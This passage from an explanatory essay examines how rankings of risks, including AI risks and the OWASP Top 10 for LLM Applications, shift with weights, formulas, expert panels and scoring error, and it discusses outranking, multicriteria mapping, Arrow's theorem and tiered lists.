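Rescaling sets the lowest value on the list to 0 and the highest to 1. A risk with a low Q ranks near the top. The analyst chooses v, usually 0.5. Setting v to 1 gives an ordinary additive ranking, and lower values of v penalise a risk for doing badly on any one criterion.

In the two-criterion example, suppose severity's weight is 0.4. Fraud ranks first on the additive score, with 3.8 against 3.6 for privacy. With the same expert judgments and weights, VIKOR with v at 0.5 ranks privacy first, with a Q of 0.04 against 0.20 for fraud, because fraud has the lowest severity on the list while privacy scores moderately high on both criteria. Fraud would rank first under VIKOR only if v were above about 0.83.

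*A comparative analysis of Fuzzy AHP and Fuzzy VIKOR methods* (Mehrparvar, Majak and Karjust, 2024) found much less movement in a study of a real system. Six experts compared seven sources of risk for a self-driving shuttle developed at Tallinn University of Technology. Both methods gave the same top five in the same order: sensors, the low-level control system, mechanical faults, cybersecurity and weather. Fuzzy AHP put the communication link sixth and the performance of the main computer and its AI seventh, and fuzzy VIKOR reversed them.

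Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.96. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, is 0.90. The researchers call this good agreement. They also validated their fuzzy AHP results against an earlier study, but that study used the same experts' judgments.

Agreement of this kind shows that the choice between the two formulas made little difference, not that the experts were right. If all six experts had underestimated failures of the shuttle's AI because they had seen few of them, both formulas would have ranked those failures too low. *Risk assessment based on a new decision-making approach with fermatean fuzzy sets*, the study of a plastic moulding machine, makes a similar mistake by treating similar results from four ranking methods as evidence that its own method was effective. All four methods used the same fuzzy AHP weights, and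 they still disagreed about which hazard was the least risky.

A high correlation can also hide the change that readers care about most. On a list of 24 risks, swapping first and second place leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.999. Researchers should therefore report any change among the top few entries as well as the correlation.

A comparison with separate evidence is a harder test. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the practitioners' vote behind that list with a ranking based only on incident data. Both are leaders of the OWASP project, but they describe the analysis as exploratory and unofficial. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. Kappa and Spearman's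 correlation aren't directly comparable, but the two sources of evidence agreed much less than the two formulas did.

### Four sources of movement

A ranking can move because of its weights, its formula, the panel's membership, or errors in the scores. An analyst should vary each one while holding the other three fixed, because they call for different remedies. Adding experts, for instance, would make the result depend less on who happened to join the panel, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about values.

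| Source | What the analyst varies | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All weights that someone involved would defend | How often each risk takes each rank, and the weights at which the leader changes |
| Formula | The rule for combining the same scores | Every pair of risks that changes order |
| Panel | Which experts are included | A range of ranks for each risk |
| Scoring error | Scores, by as much as experts' answers vary on a repeat | How often each pair keeps its order |

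#### Panel membership

The quickest check is to leave out one expert at a time. Suppose five experts give severity weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9 in the two-criterion example. The average is 0.55, which puts privacy first. Leaving out either one of the two lowest weights raises the average above 0.6 and puts weapons first, while leaving out either one of the two highest lowers it below 0.5 and puts fraud first. Privacy stays first only if the expert left out is the one who gave 0.55.

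For a larger panel, the resampling method behind the Delphi study's intervals can also give a range for each risk's rank. The analyst resamples the experts several thousand times, keeping all of each expert's answers together, and ranks the risks each time. The analyst then reports the range that contains 95% of each risk's ranks.

The Delphi study published no such ranges, but its intervals for the probabilities of catastrophe allow a rough estimate. If the averages vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a redrawn panel would put dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. It would put them above power centralisation about 81% of the time, and above false information more than 99% of the time. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly even though their order is nearly certain,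 so overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. The assumption of independence is doubtful because many experts rated several risks, but Saeri and colleagues released the data, so anyone could do the full calculation.

Resampled panels would share any bias in the original panel, where 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. The intervals may also be too narrow, because resampling treats the experts' final answers as independent even though they saw one another's answers between rounds.

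#### Scoring error

Experts might give different scores if someone asked them again a month later. Asking part of the panel twice would show how large this error is. In the two-criterion example, fraud leads privacy by 0.2 when severity has a weight of 0.4. If each severity score is equally likely to be right, one level too high, or one level too low, fraud stays ahead in only two thirds of cases.

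Lambros and Wilson estimated a similar error for incidents. Language models had sorted the incident reports into categories, and a reviewer checked a sample by hand. The models were right 93% of the time when they assigned an incident to prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they assigned one to weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (the numerical form in which such systems store text). After correction for these errors, prompt injection ranked 12th of the 20 candidate risks by incidents. The 90% interval ran from 4th to 18th, so a list that gave only the rank would hide how uncertain it was.

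The same study also claims that the experts' ranking is robust because a later test of four language models didn't change it. That test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four models had already helped sort the incidents. The models can't affect the votes, and the incident data carry only 25% of the weight in the combined list. One of the study's two authors reviewed the incidents. His first answers, given before he saw the models' labels, differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, so a second reviewer might have corrected the errors differently.

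#### Varying several sources together

After the separate tests, the analyst should vary everything at once, since two small changes can together reverse an order that neither would reverse alone. Lambros and Wilson did part of this by combining 16,000 random draws from the uncertain vote with draws from the uncertain incident rates and recording each risk's position every time. But they held the weights at 75% and 25%. Misinformation ranked 13th in the vote and 2nd by incidents, so its position depends heavily on those weights, and the published range of positions doesn't include that uncertainty.

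They also tried a second formula, which combined the two rankings using only their order. Kendall's tau between the two results was about 0.87, which for ten risks means that about three pairs changed order. They say the formulas disagree only about whether prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure comes first, but a single swap would give a tau of 0.96. The other changes may have been among entries that the researchers regard as too close to rank.

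### The case against one list

If the ranking depends on choices that reasonable people make differently, a single published list may suggest more agreement than exists. Critics of single lists have proposed two main alternatives, and a theorem about voting supports their doubts.

#### Outranking

Bernard Roy developed the ELECTRE methods in France in the 1960s. They compare options two at a time and allow for neither to rank above the other. In a simple version, one risk outranks another if the criteria on which it scores at least as high together have enough weight, and if the other risk does not score far higher on any single criterion.

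Suppose an organisation applies this to the invented table without tractability and gives the four remaining criteria equal weight. One risk outranks another only if it scores at least as high on criteria carrying at least 75% of the weight and is not three or more points behind on any criterion. Privacy then outranks overreliance and fraud, and overreliance outranks fraud. Weapons neither outranks nor is outranked by any of them. It scores at least as high as fraud on three of the four criteria, but does not outrank it because fraud is four points ahead on likelihood.

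This result describes the table better than a single order does. Three of the risks are similar enough to compare, but weapons is much graver and much less likely, so its place depends almost entirely on how an organisation weighs severity against likelihood. The weakness of outranking is that someone has to choose the thresholds. With a threshold of half the weight, for example, privacy would also outrank weapons.

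#### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy at the University of Sussex, developed multicriteria mapping in the 1990s and used it with Sue Mayer to study genetically modified crops. In separate interviews, participants choose their own criteria, give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and set their own weights. They can also add options. The results show how well each option does from each participant's point of view, and under what assumptions, without merging the views into one ranking.

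In the two-criterion example, a map could show that fraud scores from 2 to 5 across all possible weights, weapons from 1 to 5, overreliance from 2 to 4, and privacy only from 3 to 4. A real map would also show who held which view. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 *Nature* article, Stirling argued that experts should give plural and conditional advice, which makes clear how different assumptions lead to different conclusions. For AI risks, such advice might be "weapons first if severity counts for more than 60%, otherwise privacy or fraud".

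However, a map of dozens of interviews is hard to read and easy to use selectively. For example, a minister who already wanted to fund work on fraud could find a perspective that supported that choice.

#### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and produce a consistent order. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group's ranking must do so too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking may always decide the result.

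Three invented experts who accept every score in the invented table can run into this difficulty because they use different weights:

| Expert | Weights | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Severity 0.3, likelihood 0.7 | Fraud, privacy, weapons |
| B | Severity 0.58, likelihood 0.42 | Privacy, weapons, fraud |
| C | Severity 0.6, tractability 0.4 | Weapons, fraud, privacy |

Two of the three rank fraud above privacy, two rank privacy above weapons, and two rank weapons above fraud, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Adding up the ranks leaves the risks tied, with a total of 6 each.

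Averaging scores, weights or probabilities avoids Arrow's result, because it uses the size of the experts' numbers as well as their order. Averaging the three experts' weights puts fraud first with 3.52, followed by privacy with 3.37 and weapons with 2.97. But two of the three experts would rank weapons above fraud. Averaging also assumes that a weight of 0.6 means the same thing to every expert. That assumption is safer for forecasts of defined harms, since a 10% chance of a million deaths means much the same whoever states it.

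The theorem shows that the choice of pooling rule affects the result and that every rule has faults, but not that a group ranking is worthless. An organisation should therefore state which rule it used.

### Why budgets still need an order

The usual reply to these criticisms is that budgets are limited. An agency that can pay for only one new programme has to choose between fraud and weapons, even if they are classed as incomparable under an outranking method. Publishing a list, even one with a known flaw, at least lets outsiders challenge it. If the agency publishes none, officials will still set an order in a budget meeting, where nobody outside can see the weights they used.

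This is a good argument for making a decision, but a decision rarely needs a complete ranking. If the agency can fund work on two of the four risks in the two-criterion example, it needs to know which two rank highest but not their order, because it will fund both. Privacy is in the top two under every weight, and overreliance never is. Whether fraud or weapons takes the other place depends on whether severity's weight is above or below four sevenths (about 0.57), and the agency's board can debate that question directly.

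An organisation can base its budget on a separate ranked list of actions instead of the ranking of dangers. The order of the actions may be clear even when the order of the dangers isn't.

### Tiers as a compromise

Tiers divide a list into groups and leave each group unordered. Lambros and Wilson sort the ten OWASP risks into three tiers. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure form the first, with a 99% and 95% chance, respectively, of ranking in the top three. The second contains excessive agency (an AI system with more freedom to act than it needs), supply chain weaknesses, and the poisoning of data and models. The other five risks form the last tier, and Lambros and Wilson don't rank four of them because the random draws don't separate them.

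OWASP's published list has the same three groups but numbers every entry from 1 to 10. Misinformation is 7th and improper handling of a model's output is 10th, although the analysis found no reliable difference between the two. A security team that works down the list and runs out of money after the eighth entry would leave the last two untreated for no good reason.

Tiers still need boundaries, and these can be as arbitrary as the ranks they replace. Lambros and Wilson group risks whose ranges overlap "enough", without giving a figure. They put unbounded consumption, in which a system uses up too much computing power or money, at the top of the last tier. It reached the top five in about a third of the draws, while the other four risks in that tier did so less than 5% of the time. A slightly more generous rule would have moved it up to the second tier.

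Overlap between rank ranges is also an awkward basis for tiers. Suppose one risk ranks between 1st and 4th, a second between 3rd and 7th, and a third between 6th and 9th. The second overlaps with both of the others, which don't overlap with each other. Any set of tiers must therefore either separate two risks that overlap or group two that don't.

A clearer rule would place a risk in a higher tier only if it ranks above every risk in the lower tier in at least 90% of the draws. The organisation should set this threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to move a favoured risk. The threshold is still a convention, and 80% might produce different tiers.

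In the two-criterion example, this rule would put all four risks in one tier. Fraud and privacy rank above overreliance under practically every weight, but weapons ranks above it under only half the weights, so no boundary can separate overreliance from the rest. The single tier would not show two comparisons that hardly depend on the weights. An organisation that publishes tiers should therefore also list the pairs whose order is settled, such as privacy above overreliance, even when both are in the same tier.
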